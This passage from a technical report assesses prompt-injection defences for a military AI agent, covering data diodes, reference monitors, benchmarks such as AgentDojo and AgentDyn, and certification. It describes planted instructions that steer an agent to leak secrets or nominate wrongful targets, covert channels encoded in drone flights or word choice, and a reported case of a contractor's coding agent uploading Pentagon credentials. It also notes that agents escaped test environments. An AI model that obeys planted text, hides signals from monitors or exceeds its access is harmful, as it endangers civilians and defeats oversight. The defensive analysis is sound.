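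The governor stores each rule as a prohibition or an obligation, with a description, a switch that turns it on for a mission, and a logical condition. One prohibition applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Two people must approve any change to the rules that represent the law of war.

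If the robot may fire, another component compares weapons and firing positions to find the combination that neutralises the target with the least expected harm to others. If the expected harm is still too high for the target's military importance, the component blocks the shot.

Arkin's team ran the prototype in simulation and showed that software can store and enforce the first group of rules. The rest depended on two assumptions. The first was that robots would eventually identify targets accurately despite the confusion of battle. The governor attached a degree of certainty to each identification, but a high degree of certainty does not rule out that the enemy staged the evidence. The second was that someone could state in advance how much harm each level of military importance justifies. The program can easily compare the two numbers, but choosing them is the difficult legal question.

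In a report quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin described the report's steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The stated aim was to build robots that would comply with international law and behave more ethically than human soldiers. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use the system.

Other researchers have used deontic logic, a family of formal systems for reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute proposed that a robot should act only when it can prove in such a logic that the action is permissible. The proof makes the reasoning checkable, but it depends on premises such as "this vehicle is a launcher". If the vehicle is actually a farmer's lorry, a valid proof can still permit the strike.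 Arkin's prototype used simpler true-or-false logic and depended on its premises in the same way.

In December 2024, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced seven contracts for its ASIMOV programme. The contractors are to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Unlike the governor, a benchmark cannot refuse a call, but it could help a brigade find the situations in which a written policy works badly.

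### Whether law can be coded

Some lawyers and philosophers argue that encoding rules of engagement as machine-checked policies misunderstands law. Legal terms have clear cases and uncertain ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle. Proportionality has few clear cases, because it weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Two reasonable commanders can disagree about whether to strike a launcher beside a house. Writing a numerical limit into a program lets someone who has not seen the house settle that disagreement in advance.

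The argument also concerns responsibility. The law applies to people, who can be asked for their reasons and punished. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon did. Arkin's group replied that responsibility can be made clear, and that building rules into the robot weakens his objection.

Defenders of machine-checked policies can accept most of this and answer that they are coding only minimum conditions. The nominate_target policy rejects calls that fail those conditions and sends the rest to people, who must still judge whether each strike is lawful. If the policy blocks a lawful strike, the brigade loses an opportunity but breaks no law of war.

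This reply works for the policy as written, but it would not rescue the part of Arkin's design that weighs harm against military importance. The floor may also lead tired reviewers to treat a pass as clearance. Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 attempted nominations would be unlawful, and the floor refuses 20 of those and 5 lawful ones. The staff then receive 75, of which 10 are unlawful. They see fewer bad cases, which is the floor's purpose, but the unlawful share has dropped from 30% to about 13%, and all 10 satisfy all eight lines. A brigade could check for this problem by including in its exercises some nominations that pass every line but should be rejected, and counting how many its officers catch.

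## Data diodes and isolated enclaves

A reference monitor protects the brigade only if every call passes through it and nobody can tamper with it. If the monitor, the agent and the residents' messages share one network, both conditions depend on software settings that an intruder might change. Armed forces protect their most sensitive computers by physically separating them in an enclave, a network or computing environment with controlled entry and exit. Data often enters through a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction.

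### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two fibres, one for each direction, with a light source and a light detector at both ends. A data diode lacks the parts for one direction. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes one such device, made by the Dutch company Fox Crypto. A photocell converts light from the sending network into an electrical signal. That signal drives a light source, which shines into a single fibre leading to the receiving network. The port on the receiving side has no detector, so light sent back into it has no effect. The device contains no software, memory or settings, so an attacker has nothing to reprogram.

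A data diode could also leak information through its power supply. If someone on the receiving network could switch the diode off and on, the sending network's link would drop and return in a pattern that could carry a message, like Morse code. The diode therefore needs a power source that the receiving network cannot control.

### Traffic that needs a reply

Many network protocols need replies even when the data flows one way. To send a file over TCP, for example, a computer first sends a connection request and waits for an answer. The receiver then confirms each part of the file as it arrives, and the sender resends any part that goes unconfirmed. No answer can cross back through a data diode, so the transfer never starts.

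Because a data diode blocks replies, engineers put a proxy on each side, a computer that stands in for the one at the far end. The sending proxy accepts a resident's message over an ordinary connection and supplies the confirmations itself. It then splits the message into numbered packets and sends them through the diode using UDP, a protocol that expects no reply. The receiving proxy puts the packets back in order and delivers the message inside the enclave over another ordinary connection. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025), the public specification of a Danish diode, also describes a dedicated server on each side.

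The sending proxy cannot detect lost packets, and the Arbit specification does not guarantee delivery. If a report takes 100 packets and the link loses each one with probability 0.1%, the probability that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the proxy sends every packet twice and the losses are independent, this falls to about 0.01%. Losses often come in bursts, so the proxy should wait briefly between copies. The packet numbers let the enclave detect a gap, but someone has to request the missing report by another route.

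A diode also prevents the agent from searching databases outside the enclave, so the outside feeds have to push in everything that might matter, and search_reports has to work on a local copy. This takes more storage, but nobody outside can learn from the agent's searches which bridge the brigade is interested in.

The US Naval Research Laboratory's network pump lets data into an enclave and only confirmations back out. If an enemy controls software on both sides, the software inside the enclave can still signal by confirming promptly or late. Each confirmation then carries up to one bit, so 20 of them could carry a six-digit grid reference. The pump sends confirmations at partly random times, which slows such a signal but does not rule it out.

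### Firewalls, air gaps and cross-domain solutions

| Arrangement | What joins the two networks | Can a reply come back? | Does anything check the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Nothing, so people carry files across | Only if someone carries it | Only if someone scans the files |
| Firewall | Software that applies rules to traffic | Yes | Usually just addresses and protocols |
| Data diode | One-way hardware | No | No |
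| Cross-domain solution | Filters on a hardened computer, often with diodes | Only if it has a return path | Yes |

A firewall normally lets a computer inside the network open outside connections and receive replies, so a hijacked agent can hide stolen data in a permitted web request. An air gap prevents live connections, but someone can still bring in a file on a memory stick. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, probably reached the isolated network at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant on removable drives. It carried its own instructions and damaged centrifuges without needing a reply from outside.

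A cross-domain solution moves data between networks at different security levels and checks it on the way. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), contrasts it with a firewall, which connects networks at the same level and closes connections that are normally open, while a cross-domain solution opens a few that are normally closed. A cross-domain solution also examines the data itself, not only the packets that carry it, and can change the classification marking as the data crosses.

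Filters at an enclave's boundary can remove malicious content and reduce leaks, for example by stripping a hidden program from a document or rejecting a message with a forbidden marking. But an instruction planted for an AI agent is ordinary English, so a filter that looks for programs will miss it. A filter that passes only records in a declared format does better because it discards free text.

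### What each direction protects

An inbound diode protects the enclave's secrets. Suppose a resident's message tells the agent to post the patrol reports on a public website and to nominate a farmhouse as a target. Even if the message completely misleads the model, the agent cannot post anything back through the diode. It can still nominate the farmhouse if nominate_target is available inside the enclave, because the diode delivers planted instructions and true sightings alike. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, BSI (2026), certified that data leaves the Arbit diode "without further processing".

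An outbound diode protects the enclave from outside influence. In Arbit's example, a nuclear plant sends its logs to an outside analyst, but nothing the analyst's network sends can reach the plant's controls. Secrets can still leave through the diode. In terms of integrity and confidentiality labels, an outbound diode enforces only the rule that untrusted data may not flow to trusted places, while an inbound diode enforces only the rule that secret data may not flow to public ones.

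An agent that only reads and advises can run behind an inbound diode, because the officer reads its answer on a screen inside the enclave and orders the drone by radio. An agent that sends the drone itself needs an outbound path. The security claims for the Fort Fox diode assume that the two networks have no connection except diodes pointing the same way. If a brigade adds another diode to carry orders back to the network the reports came from, it breaks that assumption, because the two one-way links together form an ordinary two-way connection through the agent.

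### The drone request across the enclaves

In this hypothetical layout, the brigade can keep most of the protection by sending orders to a different network from the one that supplies the public reports, and by putting the agent's two models in separate enclaves.

1. Residents' messages and public posts arrive on a network connected to the internet. A proxy pushes copies through a diode into the reader enclave.
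2. In the reader enclave, a separate quarantined model reads each message and fills in a form that gives the grid cell and time of any launcher it mentions. This enclave contains no tools and no secrets.
3. A filter, which is an ordinary program on its own computer, discards any record that does not match the form exactly. It labels the rest untrusted and sends them through a diode into the planner enclave.
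4. The planner enclave contains the officer's terminal, the patrol reports and the privileged model. The model searches the records and reports, and writes a call to task_sensor.
5. The reference monitor runs on a separate computer with the only cable out. It checks the call, then writes the order itself from the approved drone number and cell, and sends it through a diode to the drone control network.
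6. The drone's pictures return through a diode to the reader enclave, because an enemy can stage what a camera sees.

The pictures complete a loop from the planner to the drone and back, so an enemy inside the drone control network could see the planner's orders and send something back. The loop is tolerable only because it carries short orders in one direction and short forms in the other. The drone control network must also have no link to the internet, or the loop would lead back to the residents' messages.

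In this layout, a planted message cannot make the quarantined model reveal a hidden observation post, because that model never receives the patrol reports. However, the planner cannot ask it a follow-up question. If the officer wants to know whether the vehicle left tracks, and the form has no field for tracks, someone has to read the message.

| What the enemy takes over | What the enemy can do | What the layout still prevents |
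|---|---|---|
| The quarantined model | Send false records in the permitted form | Reading secrets or ordering a flight directly |
| The planner, through text the officer pastes in | Make any call the policy permits | Any order that bypasses the monitor |
| The drone control network | Redirect drones and fake pictures | Reading the patrol reports |
| The reference monitor | Send any order, and secrets with it | A direct route to the internet |

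The receiving proxy is another target, because it opens files that the enemy may have written. A flaw in its software could let an attacker take over the computer with a malformed picture. The attacker could not control the computer in real time through the diode, but could put all the instructions in the picture, as Stuxnet's makers built theirs into the worm. The filter therefore needs to run on a separate computer, so that an attacker who controls the proxy still has to get past it.

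### What an order can reveal

Any path out can carry a hidden message. If policy lets drone 2 visit any of 10,000 cells, each flight can carry up to 13.3 bits to someone who sees where the drone goes. Planted text that reached the planner could make it encode the six-digit grid reference of a hidden post, which needs 19.9 bits, in two flights that look like routine searches. The enemy would have to supply the encoding in advance and locate each flight to within 100 metres, so the practical danger is smaller than one would infer from these figures.

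If the monitor accepts only five named crossings, each flight carries 2.3 bits and the same message takes nine flights. A limit of three flights then blocks most of the message, but the drone can search only those five crossings.

Free-text messages to other units can carry far more hidden information, because a model can hide a signal in its choice between two equally good words. A release filter can check the recipient, the fields and the classification marking, but it cannot detect this kind of signal.

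The filter also depends on correct markings. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a memo that orders a small trial of AI-assisted classification within six months. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that this could reduce over-classification but also produce mistakes faster. The article does not connect the trial with cross-domain devices, but if a release filter did rely on markings from such a system, planted text that changed a marking could let out data the filter should have blocked.

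### Official requirements

The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for American cross-domain solutions through its National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office. Its strategy, Raise the Bar, covers their design, development, testing and use. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the strategy applies to all cross-domain solutions that protect classified US information and to those for export. Adam notes that the office updates the requirements every year and has a separate document for one-way taps and diodes. It distributes these documents through restricted government sites.

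Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ* states that data going to or from a high-threat network must cross one-way hardware, and the company's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* gives the internet and a coalition partner's network as examples. Owl sells diodes, so it has an interest in a strict reading of the requirement. If this reading is right, the brigade's public feeds need a diode or equivalent hardware, and an ally's reports may need one too.

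A new or modified device has to pass tests in a laboratory that the NSA office has certified. Military networks may use only devices on the office's approved list, and a device undergoes further tests where it is installed. Adam estimates that a new device takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so he recommends buying or modifying an existing one. He also lists a test for filter rules, which suggests that adding a field for tracks to the brigade's form could take more than a quick software change. Devices for field use need active protection against tampering and leaking signals through electromagnetic emissions.

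Diodes can also be certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard with seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). The level measures how thoroughly evaluators examined a product's security claims, so a product with a narrow claim can reach the top level. Fox Crypto claims EAL 7 with additions for its diode, a level that requires a formal mathematical model of the security policy. In February 2026, BSI certified the Arbit diode at EAL 7 with one addition, valid until February 2031. The certificate covers only the claim that no information passes backwards when trained staff install the diode according to its instructions, not the proxies or the content of the reports. Allies may also want their own checks, because the European agreement recognises this certificate only up to EAL 4 and the wider international one only up to EAL 2.

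The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires a cross-domain solution between any SECRET or TOP SECRET network and a network in a different security domain. The solution must have separate inward and outward paths, each with its own security functions. Diodes on one-way links to these networks need a high-assurance evaluation. The Directorate's earlier guidance (2022) gives the example of bringing public data into a SECRET analysis system, which is close to what the brigade does with residents' messages. The 2026 rules for cross-domain solutions and diodes do not distinguish between data for a human analyst and data for an AI model, so they contain no specific protection against text that a model would obey but a person would not.

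In July 2026, Australia led joint guidance on isolating vital systems in critical infrastructure. According to the security vendor OPSWAT, the guidance accepts software-defined separation as an interim measure but not as a long-term substitute for physical or cryptographic isolation. Software-only network limits failed in AI laboratories in 2026, when agents reached systems outside their test environments.

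### A coding agent on a Pentagon network

An agent behind an inbound diode cannot use a model on a company's servers, because every step of the agent loop would have to send the conversation out. The brigade has to run the model inside the enclave. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, describes a task force that will assess how the US military and the NSA can safely run commercial models on their most classified networks. A force with no arrangement to run commercial models on its own networks may have to use an open-weight model, which is usually easier to hijack.

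On 29 October 2026, WIRED published an account of an agent that kept its outside connection. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) reports that, according to unnamed sources, an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon system earlier that year. Several intelligence agencies used the system, which ran on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, and held restricted but unclassified information. The contractor reportedly gave the agent login credentials to automate writing code and creating cloud servers, which gave it administrative access for about two months.

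The agent appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) reports that a US standards agency had previously flagged the site for a flaw that could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case, and WIRED found no indication that hackers reached a classified system.

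Accenture says the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit." It did not name the investigators or say whether it was denying the connection itself. The Pentagon declined to comment on its networks. The headline of *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'* (Collins, 2026) presents the data transfer as fact, but the public evidence comes from WIRED's sources.

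If the account is accurate, an inbound diode would have blocked the upload. It would also have stopped the agent from working, since the agent needed the internet. A useful version of the agent on an isolated network would need a local model and credentials limited to its task.

A diode would protect less against code the agent wrote. WIRED noted that the military often tests tools on NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that code could behave normally on NIPRNet and do something malicious on a classified network. Approved software enters an enclave in the direction the diode permits, so people have to inspect it before it crosses, especially if it will run on the same computer as the reference monitor.

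## What the designs stop and what they cost in tests

A laboratory can test a data diode for one property, that nothing passes backwards through it. The software designs have to work for an agent whose behaviour changes from task to task, so researchers give the agent a set of tasks, plant hostile text in what it reads, and count the results. Much of the published evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work.

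### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four kinds of software that an assistant might use, each with its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals.

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Team messaging | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
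| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The test cases pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite, so the banking suite, with 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, has 144 cases. In each case, the software puts the attacker's text somewhere the agent will look while it does the task.

An ordinary program then compares the mailbox or bank account before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The program produces three scores:

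- Usefulness without attack is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- Attack success is the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The scores mean little separately, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

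The undefended rate depends heavily on how the attacker words the text. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, ran the 629 cases against an undefended agent with seven standard wordings. Six succeeded in 2.1% to 3.6% of cases, and the seventh in 45.1%. Many later papers use the seventh, which came with the benchmark, and newer models have probably seen it in training. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that it never succeeded against two undefended 2026 models, although the test covered only 20 banking cases. A low attack success rate on a recent model may therefore show only that the model recognises a well-known test.

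### Why office tasks are a weak guide to military work

Few AgentDojo tasks require the agent to change its plan, so the benchmark overstates how well designs with fixed plans perform. Speed doesn't affect the score either, so an agent that takes five minutes to book a hotel scores the same as one that takes five seconds. For an agent with weapons authority, a five-minute delay could give a launcher time to leave the bridge.

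The attack success rate also counts every attack equally. Suppose design A lets through 2 of 200 attacks, both of which put a farmhouse on the strike list, and design B lets through 10 of 200, all of which waste a drone flight. Design A has the lower rate, 1% against 5%, but a brigade would choose design B.

AgentDojo's attackers mostly want an action that the user did not ask for, so the scores show little about false values in calls that the user did ask for. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the planner leaves this problem open. They also found that in 17% of cases the tools needed for the user's task are enough to achieve the attacker's goal, so a list of permitted tool names cannot stop those attacks. In their test, GPT-4o chose the tools for each task before it read any data, which cut attack success to 7.5%, from nearly half for an undefended GPT-4o agent.

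The first version of the benchmark contained only text and started each case with a fresh conversation, but a headquarters agent may read drone pictures and work through a whole night's requests in one session.

Finally, an enemy in war may control more of the material an agent reads than the attacker in these tests does. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, argues that AgentDojo makes its attacker too strong by letting them write in the main text of a harmless person's website. It confines the attacker to places such as advertising space. That limit is sensible for an office, but an enemy can write every word of a captured document.

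### Results from the designers' own tests

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that runs a plan as a program, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its developers' 2025 tests with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Narisetty and colleagues, who relay these figures, add that no attack succeeded within the developers' threat model. That threat model excludes planted text that only makes the agent's written answer misleading, though such text could still matter to an officer who acts on the answer.

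Costa and colleagues reported in 2025 that FIDES, Microsoft's label-based design, stopped every injection in the suite when its policy checks were on. With the checks off, FIDES and every other planner they tested let attacks through, so hiding untrusted text from the planner was not enough. Costa and colleagues had fitted the labels to the benchmark's attacks, an advantage a brigade would not have.

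Costa and colleagues found that, with the checks off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced usefulness by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. FIDES does better with the checks on because the basic agent reads untrusted text directly and then loses the authority to make many calls, while FIDES keeps that text hidden and can go on working. The comparison with the checks on is more relevant for a brigade that has already decided to enforce such a policy.

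The figures for Progent also come from its designers, Shi and colleagues, who report that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. They wrote further attacks aimed at the model that drafts Progent's rules, and these succeeded in roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of cases with GPT-4o.

The three designs can't be ranked by these numbers, which measure different things. CaMeL's 77% is the share of tasks completed, FIDES's 6.3% is a loss measured with its protection switched off, and Progent's 1.0% is the share of attacks that succeeded. The teams also used different models and wrote their own policies. Ranking the designs would require one team to test all three with the same model, attacks and amount of policy work.

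### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model run on their own hardware. They used the first eight user tasks in three AgentDojo suites and repeated everything three times. The percentages below are averages of those runs, and the attack success rates cover attacks made with and without knowledge of the defence.

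| Suite | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adapted attack | Usefulness under attack, undefended | Usefulness under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Team messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

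Progent's protection held on a model much weaker than the one Shi and colleagues used for their adapted attacks. In the office suite, this small model ignored the planted text even without Progent, which halved usefulness there and added no protection. The evidence for protection therefore comes from the other two suites.

Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The attack designed to take Progent into account did worse on average than the standard one, so it may have been weak. They tested only one such attack, and didn't test attacks that software had optimised using the model's parameters or attacks that stayed within permitted actions. They also used the small model to draft the policies, and left out the travel suite because the model kept getting stuck in long loops. The results are preliminary and haven't been peer reviewed, and the team's company sells agent security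 tools. The study supports the view that a rule-checking program is harder to defeat than a filter, but it doesn't show how Progent would fare against a capable attacker.

### Tasks that need replanning

AgentDyn, published in February 2026, has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in online shopping, software projects and daily life. In every task, the agent must change its plan based on what it finds. The average task takes 7.1 steps and involves 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

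Every task also includes a helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a checkout page's request for a code sent by email. A brigade's agent would be in the same position if a neighbouring unit wrote that the bridge was mined and drones should search the northern ford instead. A design that ignores every instruction in the material it reads would not redirect the drones.

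Li, Wen and colleagues tested 12 models with CaMeL and Progent. The table gives five of them, with usefulness measured without attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Progent | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
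| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.3% | 8.3% | 0% | 22.7% | 13.6% |

CaMeL completed no tasks on any of the 12 models. No attack succeeded against it either, but this means little when the agent finishes nothing. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute its failure to complete tasks to the way it writes its whole program from the user's request and then follows it strictly. Progent can change its rules during a task, but it struggled to choose the right permissions from a larger set of tools. Its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool.

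CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn overstates its weakness, because AgentDyn contains only tasks that need replanning. If half of a brigade's requests needed replanning, a fixed-plan design that completed none of those and 80% of the rest would complete 40% of all requests.

The test also excluded the remedy that a headquarters would use most, which is asking a person for confirmation. Agents often stopped to ask the user, which lowered their scores, so Li, Wen and colleagues instructed them all to finish without asking. An agent that checks with an officer at the right moment might do much better than the agents in this test, but it would take up some of the officer's time.

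With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent lowered usefulness by 55 percentage points and attack success by only 0.7 points. The security benefit is probably larger than the test could measure. Li, Wen and colleagues say that their attacks are weak against the latest models, and an attack they adapted to the benchmark succeeded 3.0% of the time against the same model without a defense.

A test like this favours defences inside the model. Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta's researchers retrained to ignore planted instructions, completed 55.0% of AgentDyn tasks and let through 9.0% of attacks, which looks like the best compromise in the study. However, Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues, whose adapted attacks broke most of twelve published defences, succeeded against it 96% of the time.

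### Tests on 2026 models

Li and colleagues, who built PACE, published a wider comparison in October 2026, for which they ran several rival designs on three recent models. CaMeL did much worse on AgentDojo than its developers had reported.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL | Usefulness, undefended | Usefulness, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 62.6% | 35.1% |
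| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 36.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% |

These rates cover only the kind of attack that worked best against each combination of model and defence, so they are higher than an average over all attacks. That could explain much of the gap between the undefended 100.0% here and the low rates elsewhere for recent models. It doesn't explain why the attack success rate against CaMeL rose from zero to more than a third. CaMeL's protection depends on the policy for each tool, and a rival team may write looser policies than the developers did. Some attacks may also fall outside the developers' threat model.

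Another of their results suggests that setting up someone else's design is difficult. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, FIDES with the Qwen model completed no tasks, and attacks succeeded more often than with no defence (40.5% compared with 19.0%). Checks on tool calls should not make attacks more likely to succeed, so the labels and policies may have been poorly fitted to the benchmark. An armed force that buys a design from one firm and has another install it could have the same problem.

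The AgentDyn result for CaMeL did hold up in the PACE tests, where CaMeL completed none of the tasks with two of the three models and 3.75% with the third.

PACE had the lowest attack success rates on AgentDojo with all three models (0%, 5.1% and 8.1%) and lost at most three percentage points of usefulness across the full benchmarks. This is the best published combination of security and usefulness in that comparison, but it comes from PACE's own designers, who used a looser configuration that their proofs do not cover. On a smaller set of AgentDyn cases, which they used to test PACE's parts separately, usefulness fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. They also ran software that searched for attacks on 30 cases. It succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, but they calculate that, with so few cases, this result is consistent with a true success rate as high as 11.4%.

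### Four costs

#### Tasks refused

Some tasks fail because the design has no way to express them, as with CaMeL on AgentDyn. Others fail because the policy blocks a legitimate call. In the banking test in *aiAuthZ*, a strict allow-list lowered usefulness from 100% to 80% on both 2026 models because it refused one legitimate payment to someone the user had never paid before. Since one refusal moved the score by 20 points, the test without attacks must have had only about five tasks, so the percentage is very rough.

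The kind of error matters more than its size. A rule built on past behaviour blocks anything new, and in a reconnaissance task the officer usually wants to see the new location.

#### Tokens

CaMeL uses 2.8 times as many tokens, which would raise a company's bill. A brigade that runs its model inside an enclave has a fixed number of processors, so it would handle fewer requests in the same time. If its processors can handle 1,000 ordinary requests an hour, they can handle about 357 at 2.8 times the tokens, and the rest wait. Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task on the small Qwen model. That figure can't be compared directly with CaMeL's, because one call may use far more tokens than another.

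#### Delay

Designers tend to report tokens used or tasks completed rather than time. Narisetty and colleagues summarize the overheads reported for seven designs, and none is in seconds. ACE takes 11 to 48 seconds per request, but that includes carrying out the task, so it does not measure added delay.

The number of model calls gives a rough estimate of the delay. If an undefended agent makes four calls of two seconds each, it takes 8 seconds. Fifteen times as many calls, made one after another, take two minutes. In that time, a launcher driving at 30 km/h covers 1 km, or ten of the grid cells in a drone order. The monitor's own check adds almost no delay because it is a short program. The delay comes from asking a model to draft and update the rules, and a brigade can avoid it by having people write them beforehand.

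#### Writing policies

That moves the work to staff. The best evidence of how much work it takes is that researchers avoid doing it. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL "requires extensive suite-specific policies". *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDyn but left it out of a second benchmark for a more technical reason. That test passed requests to the model through a single generic proxy, which could not faithfully represent CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies.

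Writing policies by hand does seem worth the effort. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent with hand-written policies against the paper's own monitor on AgentDojo, using the same model for both. Neither let any attack through. Under attack, Progent completed 59.7% of banking cases and 88.5% of office cases, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for the paper's monitor. The paper's public repository lacks the files needed to check the Progent results.

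Suppose a brigade's agent has 33 tools, the AgentDyn average, and a lawyer, an engineer and a commander each need an hour to approve each tool's policy. Approval takes 99 person-hours before the agent's first request, not counting drafting. If a change in the rules of engagement affects a third of the tools, reapproving their policies takes another 33.

### What a military benchmark would have to measure

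A military benchmark should start from real staff requests and report usefulness separately for each kind, because an average would hide where a design stops working. *AutoDojo* sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the request leaves open. Only 18 are fully specified, 30 leave a value open, and 12 leave open which action to take. The officer's request for a drone over the launcher leaves the location open, and a request to "deal with" an intruder on the network leaves the action open.

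A test would have to measure the monitor's strength separately from the model's. *Bounded Agents* does this by assuming that the attacker has already taken over the model. The test software inserts the attacker's tool call directly and checks only whether the monitor refuses it. The result would still apply after a force changed its model. The method covers only the calls that testers insert, so they would need to include the most harmful calls that the policy permits.

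False values need a separate test. Testers could place one believable but wrong location in a resident's message, a second in a patrol report that repeats hearsay, and a third in two messages that share a source. A design would gain credit for holding a nomination until an independent source confirmed the location, and lose credit for refusing every nomination.

The remaining measures follow from what the office benchmarks leave out.

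| Measure | What to record for the bridge request |
|---|---|
| Harm | Wasted flights, leaked positions and wrongful nominations, each counted separately |
| Time | Seconds from the request to the drone order, and how far the launcher has moved |
| Officer workload | Approval requests per hour, and how many wrong ones officers accept |
| Denial | How often planted text stops a legitimate flight |
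| Poor conditions | The same scores with the radio link down, a sensor missing or the policy out of date |
| Images and speech | The same scores when the untrusted input is a picture or an intercepted call |
| Policy work | Staff hours before the first request and after each change in the rules |

Denial deserves the most attention of these, because several designs respond to suspicious material by doing less. AgentDojo's score for usefulness under attack partly measures this, but it also falls when the attacker gets the agent to take an unwanted action. A headquarters needs to know whether the agent did less or did what the attacker wanted.

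The people who write the policies must not see the attacks first, or they can fit the rules to them, as the FIDES labels fitted AgentDojo's attacks. A separate team should attack the finished system with full knowledge of its policy and enough time to try again after each failure. Brigade staff should write the policies in the time they would have before a real operation. If researchers spend weeks on them instead, the benchmark will measure protection that the brigade would never have.

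## What military certification asks for

In the United States, several officials read the test results and decide whether an agent may go into service. Each is responsible for a different risk, and none certifies the agent as a whole.

| Review | What it settles | Who decides | What it would cover at the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon safety | Whether a weapon could harm its own users or go off when nobody intends it to | A safety board in the service that owns the weapon | The guided shell and any software that can fire it |
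| Airworthiness | Whether an aircraft can fly safely within stated limits | The service's airworthiness authority | The drone and its flight software, but not the choice of where it flies |
| Security authorisation | Whether the risk of attack through a network is acceptable | An authorising official, who grants an "authority to operate" | The agent, the reference monitor and their connections |
| Autonomous weapons review | Whether people keep enough judgment over the use of force | Senior Pentagon officials, under Directive 3000.09 | Probably nothing, as long as staff review each nomination |

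### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets requirements but bans no particular weapon, as the official in charge of the update told Breaking Defense (2023). An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Testers must also show that it works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The 2012 version already listed enemy cyber attack among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

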